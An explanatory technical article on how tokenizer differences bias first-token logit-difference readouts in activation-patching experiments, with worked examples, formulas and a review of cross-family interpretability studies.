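# Tokenizer-robust answer readouts for comparing interpretability results across model families

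## How interpretability experiments read an answer from a model

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. With language models, researchers usually do this by experiment. They pick a simple behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", change something inside the network, and check whether the behaviour remains. For this check they need a rule, called the readout, that turns the model's output into a number, such as how far the model scores the right answer above a wrong one.

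Some studies run the same experiment on several model families, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma or Pythia. Each family usually has its own tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so an answer that is one token in one model may be two or three in another. A readout designed for single-token answers can then measure different things in the two models, even when the code is identical.

### Tokens and vocabularies

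A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts text into them. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, the list of all tokens the model can take in or produce. Each number points to an embedding, a vector that stands for the token inside the model, and the model writes by drawing one token after another from a probability distribution over the vocabulary (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). If tokens were single characters, the vocabulary would be small but sequences would be very long. Using whole words would shorten the sequences but require an enormous vocabulary, which would still lack any word its makers had not foreseen. Most language models use something in between.

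Byte-pair encoding is a common compromise between splitting text into characters and splitting it into whole words. It starts with single characters or bytes and counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large training corpus. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To tokenize new text, it applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

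Frequency therefore decides which words stay whole. If the name Peter is very common in the corpus, its two remaining parts will at some stage be the most frequent adjacent pair, and the tokenizer will merge them into one token. The string " Mar" may also become a token early, because many names and words begin with it. But if Martin is less common, the vocabulary may fill up before " Mar" and "tin" merge, and the tokenizer will keep splitting the name in two. The meaning of the names plays no role, and another developer's corpus or a different vocabulary size can easily give the opposite result.

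Roberts and colleagues measured how large these differences are. In an extreme case, the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one tokenizer and nine in that of the early Llama models. Among the 10,000 most frequent English words, less frequent words tend to need more tokens. For words drawn at random from the dictionary WordNet, the tokenizers averaged between two and three tokens a word. Token counts also vary within a model family. One plain sentence about a fox and a hedgehog came to 18 tokens in Llama 1 and 2, 15 in Llama 3 and 16 in Llama 4.

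### Logits, softmax and log-probability

At each position in the text the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With z(t) for the logit of token t and Z for the sum,

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Z

and, taking logarithms,

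log P(t) = z(t) − log Z.

The second quantity is the token's log-probability. It is zero for a certain outcome and negative for anything less.

Logits have no natural zero point. Adding 5 to all of them multiplies exp(z(t)) and Z by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The gap between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

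The logits come from the residual stream, a vector that the model carries through its layers at each position. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) read from this vector and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLPs process each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to produce the logits.

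### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the readout changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the Eiffel Tower prompt to describe the standard form, which takes three runs.

1. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations of the components under study.
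2. In the corrupted run the model receives "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run.

If the patched run moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the third run for every attention head or every layer shows where that information matters. The prompts should differ in little besides the landmark. Zhang and Nanda also replace the key tokens with others of equal sequence length, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Whether the lengths match depends on the tokenizer.

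To put the results for different prompts on one scale, researchers compute the recovery fraction:

recovery fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the readout in that run. If the readout is, say, 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch has recovered (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6 of the difference. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Negative values occur when a component shifts the readout away from the right answer.

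The fraction becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted readouts are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a study of how Llama, Qwen and Gemma models count letters, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by keeping only prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted readouts differed by more than 0.5 and whose clean readout favoured the right answer.

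Patching can also run in the other direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If an output needs two components together, restoring only one of them does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it. Both directions need a readout, and the choice of readout can change which components seem important even within a single model.

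### Why the logit difference became the usual readout

The most obvious readout is accuracy, or whether the model gives the right answer. Others are the right answer's probability, log-probability, or logit. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for instance, measures the effect of patching by the change in the target token's logit alone. The usual choice for this kind of experiment, though, is the logit difference, which is the logit of answer a minus the logit of answer b at the last position of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several readouts, since each takes little compute, but they trust the logit difference most when the results differ.

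The logit difference is appealing partly because it equals the difference in log-probabilities. Datta and colleagues show that subtracting the log-probability of token b from that of token a cancels the normalizing term log Z, which both contain.

log P(a) − log P(b) = (z(a) − log Z) − (z(b) − log Z) = z(a) − z(b)

The logit difference between two tokens is also the difference in their log-probabilities, so the logits of other tokens don't affect it. This lets researchers study what makes a model favor one answer over another. A standard test, indirect object identification, gives the model a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Some components raise the logits of all names because a name is due at that point. They raise "Mary" and "John" alike, so they don't affect the logit difference, but they do affect the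 log-probability of "Mary". The raw logit of "Mary" can also reflect components that raise the logits of many tokens at once.

The logit difference also suits the transformer's additive structure. Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and for a fixed pair of tokens the logit difference is the projection of the final stream onto a fixed direction, apart from the normalization before the unembedding. The contributions of different components can therefore be roughly added together. Probabilities don't add up this way. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Datta and colleagues avoided probabilities in their patching scores for a related reason. Once a token has fallen out of the top predictions, its probability shrinks so fast that the recovery fraction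 becomes noisy.

Usually many components each have a partial effect on an answer, and none decides it alone. The logit difference changes with each contribution, but accuracy changes only when a contribution switches the model from one answer to the other. An experiment that measures only accuracy can therefore miss several real contributors and attribute the whole effect to the last one.

A known weakness of the difference is that it grows not only when a patch raises the right answer's score, but also when the patch merely damages the model and so lowers the wrong answer's score. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular worry in corrupted runs, where the wrong answer starts out with a high probability, and they recommend also looking at the two answers separately.

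These arguments all assume that each answer is one token. If the tokenizer splits a word, the model has logits only for the pieces, not for the word. The normalizer cancels because a and b are scored at the same position, but the second piece of a split answer is scored at a later position, with a different Z and a different residual vector. A single projection therefore can no longer score the whole answer. A partial effect on a token is a partial effect on the answer only if the token represents that answer and no other.

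Many studies meet the single-token assumption by choosing tasks with one-token answers. Zhang and Nanda used indirect-object sentences in which every name is a single token, and they ran that test on one model, GPT-2 small. Datta and colleagues worked with three model families but asked for counts of 1, 2 or 3, which a model can give with one next-token prediction.

### What a comparison across families tries to establish

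A finding about one model may be an accident of its training. If the same method finds a similar mechanism in models with other architectures and training data, the mechanism is more likely to be a general solution to the task, and the method is more likely to be sound. Differences are also informative. For example, a researcher may want to claim that a behaviour depends on a few components in one family and many in another.

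*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Their library, CircuitKIT, searches a model for a circuit, the subset of components responsible for a behaviour. They ran one discovery method on six model families, changing only the name of the model. The method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which takes much less computation than patching every connection in turn. The readout was the logit difference on two tasks, indirect object identification and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a year with a suitably larger number.

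Each circuit received two scores, both computed with the recovery fraction formula. For the patching score, activations outside the circuit came from the corrupted run, and for the ablation score, they were set to zero.

| Model | Indirect object: patching | Indirect object: ablation | Greater-than: patching | Greater-than: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
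| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The high patching scores are weaker evidence than they look, because each circuit kept about 70 per cent of the model's components. On the indirect-object task, the Gemma circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as a random set of components of the same size, compared with 7.2 times for Llama. Ablation scores on the same task varied much more than the patching scores, from 0.24 for Gemma to 1.00 for Phi-2. Seth and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that ablation scores are known to be sensitive to the values that replace the missing activations.

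The difference between 0.24 and 1.00 reflects a difference between the two circuits only if the readout measures the same thing in both models. The recovery fraction stays the same if one family's logit differences are all twice as large as another's, or all shifted by a constant. But it doesn't correct for the way the first-token readout fails, where the readout compares two answers in one family but compares an answer with a fragment that several answers share in the other. The greater-than task raises this concern because its answers are numbers, and tokenizers differ in how many digits they put in a token. When Roberts and colleagues encoded the digits of π with ten tokenizers, the most compact fit about twice as many digits into a token as the least compact.

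Seth and colleagues built a partial safeguard into the library. Before CircuitKIT runs on a user's own dataset, it checks, among other things, whether the answers are single tokens and whether clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens. Nothing in the CircuitKIT scores suggests that tokenization distorted them, but such a distortion would be hard to detect because real models differ in so many ways at once.

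### Two models that differ only in their tokenizer

In an invented example, two models, A and B, differ only in their tokenizers. They receive the same prompt, and the next word may be one of four names or some other word. Each possible next word has the same probability in A as in B. Tokenizer A keeps all four names whole. Tokenizer B keeps Peter whole but splits the other three into " Mar" and a remainder.

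| Next word | Probability in both models | Tokens in model A | Tokens in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0.30 | " Peter" | " Peter" |
| Martin | 0.20 | " Martin" | " Mar" + "tin" |
| Maria | 0.15 | " Maria" | " Mar" + "ia" |
| Mark | 0.10 | " Mark" | " Mar" + "k" |
| Anything else | 0.25 | other tokens | other tokens, none of them " Mar" |

The space inside the quotation marks is part of the token because most tokenizers attach the space before a word to that word. Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how much more likely Martin is than Peter under each model. Each word has the same probability under every model, so any difference in the readout's scores comes from the tokenizer.

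## How splitting an answer biases the first-token logit difference

Models A and B both give Martin a probability of 0.20, Peter 0.30, Maria 0.15 and Mark 0.10. In model A, " Martin" and " Peter" are single tokens, so the first-token logit difference compares the two names directly. It is ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.41, which correctly shows that Peter is more likely. In model B, Martin, Maria and Mark all start with the token " Mar", so the probability of that token is the sum for all three names, 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45. The logit difference becomes ln(0.45/0.30) = +0.41, which wrongly suggests that model B gives Martin a higher probability than Peter.

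### The bias formula

A model writes a split answer one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the remaining tokens given the first. Taking logarithms, for an answer a with first token a₁,

log P(a) = log P(a₁) + log P(rest of a | a₁).

The last term is zero if the answer is a single token, and zero or negative if it has several. Turning its sign around gives the surprisal of the remaining pieces:

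s(a) = −log P(rest of a | a₁)

Surprisal is zero when the first piece leaves no doubt about how the word continues, and it grows as other continuations become more likely. The log-probability of the first token is then log P(a) + s(a). The same holds for the other answer, b, and subtracting one from the other gives

first-token logit difference = log P(a) − log P(b) + s(a) − s(b).

The first two terms on the right are the whole-answer margin, the quantity the experimenter wanted, and the last two are the bias. For Martin in model B, the surprisal of "tin" after " Mar" is −ln(0.20/0.45) = 0.811, and the corresponding term for Peter is zero. The readout is therefore the margin of −0.405 plus a bias of 0.811, or about +0.41.

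The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any model and any tokenizer. The example also assumes that model B always writes Martin as " Mar" plus "tin". In principle a model can spell the same name with other tokens, such as " Ma" and "rtin", which would put some of Martin's probability outside " Mar". *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used sampling to estimate how much probability models give to such alternative spellings. Ignoring them changed the log-likelihood of a text by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases, though by more in data with long, complex words. The assumption therefore seems safe for ordinary names.

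The bias grows as the answer's share of the first piece's probability shrinks. Martin has 0.20 of the 0.45, or 44 per cent. A share of one half adds 0.69 to the answer's readout, and a share of one tenth adds 2.30. Both exceed the gap of 0.5 that Datta and colleagues required between clean and corrupted readouts.

The bias depends on how predictable the rest of the word is after its first piece, not on the number of pieces alone. A five-token word has almost no bias if its first piece is so unusual that only one continuation makes sense, while a two-token word can have a large bias. The prompt also affects how predictable the rest is. If a story has mentioned Martin and nobody else whose name starts with " Mar", the model will give "tin" a probability close to one after " Mar", and the bias will be close to zero. A researcher therefore can't determine the bias from the tokenizer alone, and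 it will usually vary from prompt to prompt within a dataset.

### One split answer, two split answers, and a shared first piece

If only one of the two answers splits, the bias always favours the split one, because surprisal can't be negative. The split answer will often be the rarer word, so the readout tends to make rare words look more likely than they are.

If both answers are split and their first pieces differ, the two surprisals bias the readout in opposite directions. Suppose that model B also split Peter into " Pet" and "er", and that Petra, one of the other possible words, had a probability of 0.05. The token " Pet" would then have a probability of 0.35, and the readout would be ln(0.45/0.35) = +0.25. This is closer to the true margin of −0.41 than the earlier readout was, but it still has the wrong sign. The biases cancel completely only if each answer accounts for the same share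 of its first piece's probability, which would be a coincidence.

| Comparison | First tokens | Whole-answer margin | Bias | First-token logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Peter, neither split | " Martin", " Peter" | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Martin and Peter, Martin split | " Mar", " Peter" | −0.41 | +0.81 | +0.41 |
| Martin and Peter, both split | " Mar", " Pet" | −0.41 | +0.66 | +0.25 |
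| Martin and Maria, same first piece | " Mar", " Mar" | +0.29 | −0.29 | 0 |

In the last row, the worst case, both answers begin with the same token, so the code subtracts a logit from itself. The result is zero for every prompt and every patch, no matter which name the model assigns a higher probability. The recovery fraction is then 0/0, which is undefined.

Such pairs are easy to overlook. Code that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero will report a recovery of 0, as if the patch had failed. If the researcher averages the readouts over all prompts before dividing, the pair adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so it has no effect on the result.

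A model can distinguish two answers even when they tie because they share a first token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested several ways of identifying a concept from a model's internal activations, using pairs of concepts with the same first token. There were 37 such pairs for each of the two larger models. A direction built from the first token necessarily gave both concepts in a pair the same score. Another set of directions, which the paper derives without relying on the first token alone, did separate the concepts, so the activations contained the distinction.

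### Why the recovery fraction does not repair the bias

The recovery fraction cancels any bias that is the same in all three runs, but the tokenization bias usually differs between them because the intervention changes the probabilities that determine it.

The probabilities in the running example are those of the clean run. In the corrupted run, Martin falls to 0.05 and Peter rises to 0.45. In the patched run, Martin recovers to 0.10 and Peter drops to 0.40. All other words keep their probabilities, so Maria and Mark always contribute 0.25 to " Mar".

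| Run | Martin | Peter | " Mar" in model B | Readout in A | Readout in B | s(Martin) in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | +0.41 | 0.81 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −2.20 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Patched | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −1.39 | −0.13 | 1.25 |

In model A, the patch recovers (−1.39 + 2.20) / (−0.41 + 2.20), or 45 per cent of the difference. In model B, it recovers (−0.13 + 0.41) / (0.41 + 0.41), or 34 per cent. The patch has the same effect on every word in both models, but a researcher would report that the component matters more in A.

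The two fractions differ because the probability of " Mar" also includes Maria and Mark, so it changes proportionally less than the probability of Martin. Between the clean and corrupted runs, Martin loses three quarters of its probability but " Mar" loses only a third. The surprisal of "tin" rises from 0.81 to 1.79 because Martin makes up a smaller share of the probability of " Mar", and the patch lowers that surprisal only to 1.25.

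The bias cancels when s(a) − s(b) has the same value in all three runs. Every readout then shifts by the same amount, and the shift disappears from both the numerator and the denominator. This happens, for example, if the corruption halves Martin, Maria and Mark alike and the patch raises all three to three quarters of their clean values. With Peter taking up the difference, both models then show a recovery of 52 per cent. (The fractions can also agree if the patch happens to restore the surprisal difference in the same proportion as the margin, but no experimenter could count on that.)

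A component that affects all names about equally would come close to meeting this condition. The components that patching experiments are meant to find usually don't, because they carry information about which name is right. They raise one name's probability relative to its neighbours', so the patch changes the surprisal.

The error can also make an irrelevant component look important. A different patch, applied alone to the corrupted run, might raise Maria from 0.15 to 0.30 at the expense of words outside the four names, leaving Martin at 0.05 and Peter at 0.45. Model A's readout doesn't change, so the recovery is 0, which is correct because the patch didn't affect the choice between Martin and Peter. In model B, the token " Mar" rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the readout goes from −0.41 to 0, and the recovery is 50 per cent. A researcher who ranked model B's components by recovery would put the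 component that promotes Maria above the one that restores Martin, which scored 34 per cent. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG estimate the effect of patches on this readout, so they have the same problem.

### Common words that stay whole

This bias may matter little in practice, because tokenizers keep common words whole. A model with a token for " Paris" is never trained to write the name as "P" followed by "aris", so the probability of Paris goes to its own token and none of it goes to "P".

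The objection is right about how probability moves between tokens. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows this with an artificial language of two letters, A and B, and a tokenizer that merges two adjacent A's into the token "AA". After a single "A" token, the model gives zero probability to another A, even if the original text often has consecutive A's, because the tokenizer would have encoded the pair as "AA". Similarly, model A's vocabulary could include " Mar" without that token receiving any of the 0.45 that belongs to the three names. A short token gains probability only from words that the tokenizer splits after it, so it has no general advantage over a long one.

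The first-token logit difference avoids this bias when both answers are whole tokens in every model being compared and no plausible longer word starts with either token. Many common English words meet this condition if the code encodes them with the right spacing and capitals. The condition fails more often for rare names and for words in languages that made up little of the tokenizer's training text, and it also fails for many numbers.

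Answers of several words are a separate problem, because the first token can be ambiguous even when each word is a single token. A tokenizer may well keep " New" whole, but if the question is about places, " New" could begin New York, New Zealand or New Delhi. A larger vocabulary usually wouldn't help, since many tokenizers don't merge tokens across spaces.

A one-token answer can also be the start of a longer word. If tokenizer A splits Markus into " Mark" and "us", the probability of the token " Mark" includes both names. The surprisal formula doesn't account for this because Mark has no remaining pieces. Correcting for it requires checking whether the word ends after the token.

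### How often answers share a first token

Collisions between first tokens are rare in some datasets and very common in others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) measured the share of distinct answers whose first token also begins another answer, in 47 relations such as the one between a person and the university they attended. The share was above 25 per cent in six relations. It reached 61 per cent for the names of people's mothers, 58 per cent for their fathers and 45 per cent for universities, where 29 of the 69 answers began with "University". The usual scoring method credits a model for predicting "University", which is almost no evidence that it can identify the right university.

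Collisions also occur with numeric answers. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) studies when a reasoning model settles on its final answer. It forces an answer at successive points in the model's written reasoning and measures the probability of the first token of its eventual answer. In one example, the final answer was 49, which began with the token "4", but at an earlier point other answers beginning with "4" were also candidates, so the probability of "4" overstated the model's commitment to 49. The study excludes the points where it detects such a collision and reports that the frequency of collisions varies between tasks. A tokenizer with a single token for 49 would avoid this collision, so the same measurement could be sound in one model family and misleading in another.

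*On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (2026), which studies facts that a model knows but fails to produce, illustrates how far success on the first token can overstate success on the answer. Its experiments changed the model's activations at the first step of answers that the model would otherwise have got wrong. The change produced the right first token in 82.7 to 92.5 per cent of these cases, but the right full answer in only 30.5 to 38.0 per cent. Some of the recovered tokens also begin the name of another entity, but this may not explain the whole gap, since a model may also start the right name and then finish it wrongly. A first-token readout would have counted most of the answers that were still wrong as successes.

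The other *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), subtitled *First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe of Recall Failures in LLMs*, controls for shared beginnings. It matches questions in pairs and rejects any pair in which the two answers have the same first token, or in which the first token of one answer could begin an accepted answer to the other question. Because first tokens depend on the tokenizer, it selects the eligible questions separately for each model. The same rule would remove the undefined recovery fractions from a patching dataset, but not the bias from words such as Maria that are neither of the pair's two answers.

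### What recent first-token studies controlled for

Many recent interpretability studies still read only the first token of an answer, and their safeguards guard against different errors. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) investigated why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word it was told to avoid. Rana measured the probability of the complete forbidden word, requiring the word to end there so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". However, Rana read only the word's first token to find the layers responsible.

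Rana then repeated the analysis on the 1,071 prompts, out of 2,500, whose forbidden word is normally a single token, and reports that the main results hold. The instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less when the model disobeyed than when it obeyed on the full set, and by 0.67 less on the single-token prompts. The similar figures are reassuring, but they use the complete-word probability, which splitting doesn't bias. Reporting the layer-by-layer results for the single-token prompts would test the first-token readout more directly.

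*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether a model uses the same components for a fact when the question takes a different form. It searched OLMo and Gemma models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that support one fact in one question format, using the probability of the answer's first token as a guide. In scoring, it accepted answers with different spacing or capitals, and top tokens that were the beginning of the expected token or began with it. It also compared a three-token continuation with the full answer. An answer had to pass only one of these checks.

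These rules prevent the scoring from marking a right answer wrong because of how the tokenizer split it, but it can still mark a wrong answer right. If the expected answer is United Kingdom and the model is about to write United States, the match on " United" counts as correct. Within a single model, this could affect open questions more than multiple-choice ones, because the first token of an open answer may be only part of a name, while the first token of a multiple-choice answer is the option's number, which no other option shares. The effect on the findings of Elhelo and colleagues depends on how many answers in their five datasets begin with the same token.

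Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They tracked the logits of each answer's first token across layers and found that the models first promote all suitable answers and then suppress those already given. The main results average over both models and all three datasets, and an appendix gives separate results.

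One of Yan and Jia's sample lists, for Meryl Streep, begins with *The Devil Wears Prada* and *The Iron Lady*. If both titles start with the token for "The", they have the same first-token logit at every layer, so the measurement can't show one title being suppressed while the other rises. Such ties make old and new answers look more alike, so they may have weakened the contrast that Yan and Jia found, but are unlikely to have created it.

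In the same study, attention layers promoted the answers more clearly for cities than for songs and films. City names probably have more distinctive first tokens than titles, which might explain some of the difference. But the models were also much more accurate on cities, giving three correct answers for about 70 per cent of countries compared with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of artists and actors. Rerunning the analysis on titles with distinctive first words would help separate the two explanations.

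Some studies avoid the problem. For one of its two tasks, *Reason to Rote* (2025) adds every possible answer to the tokenizer's vocabulary, so each answer is a single token. This is practical only when researchers train the model on the task themselves, because an existing model has not been trained on the new tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of models that read bar charts, instead scores the complete number.

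### The "Competition of Mechanisms" replication on Llama 3.1

A 2025 replication applied a first-token experiment designed for older models to a model family with a different tokenizer. The original study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024), gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can either recall the fact and answer "Apple" or copy "Google" from the prompt. Ortu and colleagues compared the logits of the two names and concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which one GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B give.

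Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main results for those two models. In GPT-2 small, making two heads attend five times as strongly to the false answer in the prompt raised the share of factual answers from 5 to 46 per cent. They found much less specialization in Llama 3.1 8B, where only one head contributed strongly to the false answer. Switching that head off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

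The original study had selected prompts for each model so that the answer was a single token and the model completed the unaltered sentence correctly. But Dotsinski and colleagues found that the model ranked the factual token first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts. They pooled the two sets and selected again for each model, keeping a prompt only if the model predicted the fact without the false statement and predicted one of the two candidate tokens with the false statement included. This left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama.

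The selection ensures that Llama has learned the facts, but not that the answers are single tokens for Llama, because the pool had been checked for that only with the GPT-2 and Pythia tokenizers. If Llama's tokenizer split a name, the prompt could still pass, as long as the first piece was Llama's top prediction. The paper describes no separate check for split names.

We can't conclude that tokenization caused the difference. Llama 3.1's vocabulary is more than twice the size of GPT-2's, so names that are single tokens in GPT-2 are likely to be single tokens in Llama too. Pairs of names that share a first token would reduce the measured contribution of every head, as Dotsinski and colleagues observed, but it would take a great many such pairs to flatten an average over thousands of prompts. Splitting also doesn't obviously explain why about half of the final logits of both answers appeared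 in Llama's last layer. They suggest that their method of reading logits from intermediate layers may work poorly on Llama, or that Llama spreads the task over more heads.

The choice of prompts is another possible cause. A second replication, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested only GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, and only on single-token answers, so it can't settle what happened with Llama. But it found that 62 per cent of the original GPT-2 prompts contained the right answer in the subject, as in "Nintendo DS Lite", compared with 29 per cent of the Pythia prompts. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened the same GPT-2 heads tenfold, the model gave the factual answer to 71 per cent of the prompts that contained it and to 23 per cent of the others. Selecting prompts separately for each model can therefore change how effective the heads appear, even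 when every answer is a single token.

One could check this directly for Llama by encoding both answers to each of the 13,120 prompts with its tokenizer, counting the prompts where an answer is split or both answers share a first piece, and repeating the analysis without those prompts. If the share of factual answers still rose only from about 15 to 22 per cent, splitting could not be the reason for the small rise.

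## Leading spaces, capital letters and the end of the prompt

A researcher has to know which token each answer starts with to compute a first-token readout or count how many answers a tokenizer splits. "Paris" after a space, "Paris" after a quotation mark and "PARIS" in a headline usually start with different tokens, which have different logits. Code that looks up the wrong token returns a plausible number and no error message.

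### One word, several tokens

Most tokenizers store two entries for a common word, one that includes the preceding space and one that doesn't, as *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) explains. The tokenizer chooses between them based on the character before the word, so it uses " Paris" in "lives in Paris" and "Paris" after an opening bracket. "The", "the" and "THE" are usually separate tokens too, so one word can have as many as six forms. Each form has its own embedding, which the model learns only from that form's occurrences.

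Tokenizers also mark the space in different ways. GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen use byte-level byte-pair encoding, which treats the space as a byte like any other. Their vocabulary files show it as "Ġ", so " Paris" appears as "ĠParis". Llama 2 and Gemma use SentencePiece, a tokenizer library that replaces each space with "▁" and stores "▁Paris". WordPiece, the scheme of the older BERT models, leaves the start of a word unmarked and puts "##" in front of pieces that continue one. A search for " Paris" with an ordinary space will therefore find nothing in any of these vocabulary files, even where the token exists.

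### Encoding the answer together with the prompt

The simplest way to find an answer's first token is to pass the answer to the tokenizer on its own and take the first token ID it returns. A blog post, *I blame the tokenizer*, describes how this goes wrong with Llama 2, whose tokenizer puts a special start token before every text and adds a space that the user did not type. The space merges with some words, so "hello" becomes "▁hello", but it stays a separate token before other strings, such as an emoji. The Llama 3 tokenizer doesn't add the space.

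If the code takes the first number without removing the start token, both answers have the same "first token" and the readout is zero for every prompt, as it was for Martin and Maria. Removing the start token may not be enough. The Llama 2 tokenizer adds a space before the word, so if a researcher also types one, as GPT-2's tokenizer requires, the first space may come back as a separate token for both answers. The error is harder to notice if the prompt ends in an opening quotation mark, because the readout isn't zero. The model should continue with "Paris", but the Llama 2 tokenizer returns "▁Paris", so the readout compares two tokens that the model is unlikely to write.

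The blog post's workaround is to put a particular globe emoji before the text, because that emoji is not part of any longer token, and then delete the first two tokens. This workaround is specific to Llama 2. Encoding the prompt and the answer together is a check that works with any tokenizer.

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Encode the prompt followed by the answer as one string, with the exact spacing the model should produce and the same settings for special tokens.
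3. Confirm that the second list of tokens begins with the whole of the first list.
4. Treat the remaining tokens as the answer. The readout needs the logit of the first of these.

| Prompt | Answer | End of the prompt encoded alone | Same place in the joint encoding | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | " Paris" | " in" | " in", " Paris" | passes |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in " | "Paris" | " in", " " | " in", " Paris" | fails |
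| "Hello wor" | "ld" | " wor" | " world" | fails |

The researcher should run the check for both answers in every model. If a tokenizer appends an end token to each text, the check will always fail until that setting is turned off. An answer that passes the check may still be longer than one token, and the number of remaining tokens shows whether it is.

In the second row of the table, the prompt ends in a space. The model would normally produce that space as part of the token " Paris", but here that token would add a second space. The model instead has to produce "Paris" after a separate space token, a sequence that is rare in its training data.

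### The prompt-boundary problem

When the check fails, the model can give the answer only as a token sequence that its tokenizer would not produce. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the prompt-boundary problem in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. The end of the prompt forces a token boundary where the tokenizer would not have placed one, which distorts the model's predictions.

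Their example uses the prompt "Hello wor" and the small model OLMo2-1B. The tokenizer splits the prompt into "Hello" and " wor". The model gives the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of only about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times as much, even though the shorter prompt contains less information. As with " Paris", the training text never contained " world" in pieces, so the token " wor" is evidence that the word is something other than "world". The model's most likely continuation is "l" followed by a comma.

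Few researchers would end a prompt in the middle of a word. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how often what they call the partial token problem affects prompts that end in a complete word. English prompts are mostly safe because most tokenizers split the text in front of each space before merging anything, so a prompt that ends in a complete word with no space after it also ends at a token boundary.

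Other kinds of text don't have this protection. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14 to 25 per cent of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, which joins words into compounds, the rate was 3 per cent for Gemma's tokenizer and 38 per cent for Llama 3's. In code, boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token more than half the time for every tokenizer except Gemma's. The German figures matter most for comparing model families, because the same prompts could be sound in Gemma and often distorted in Llama.

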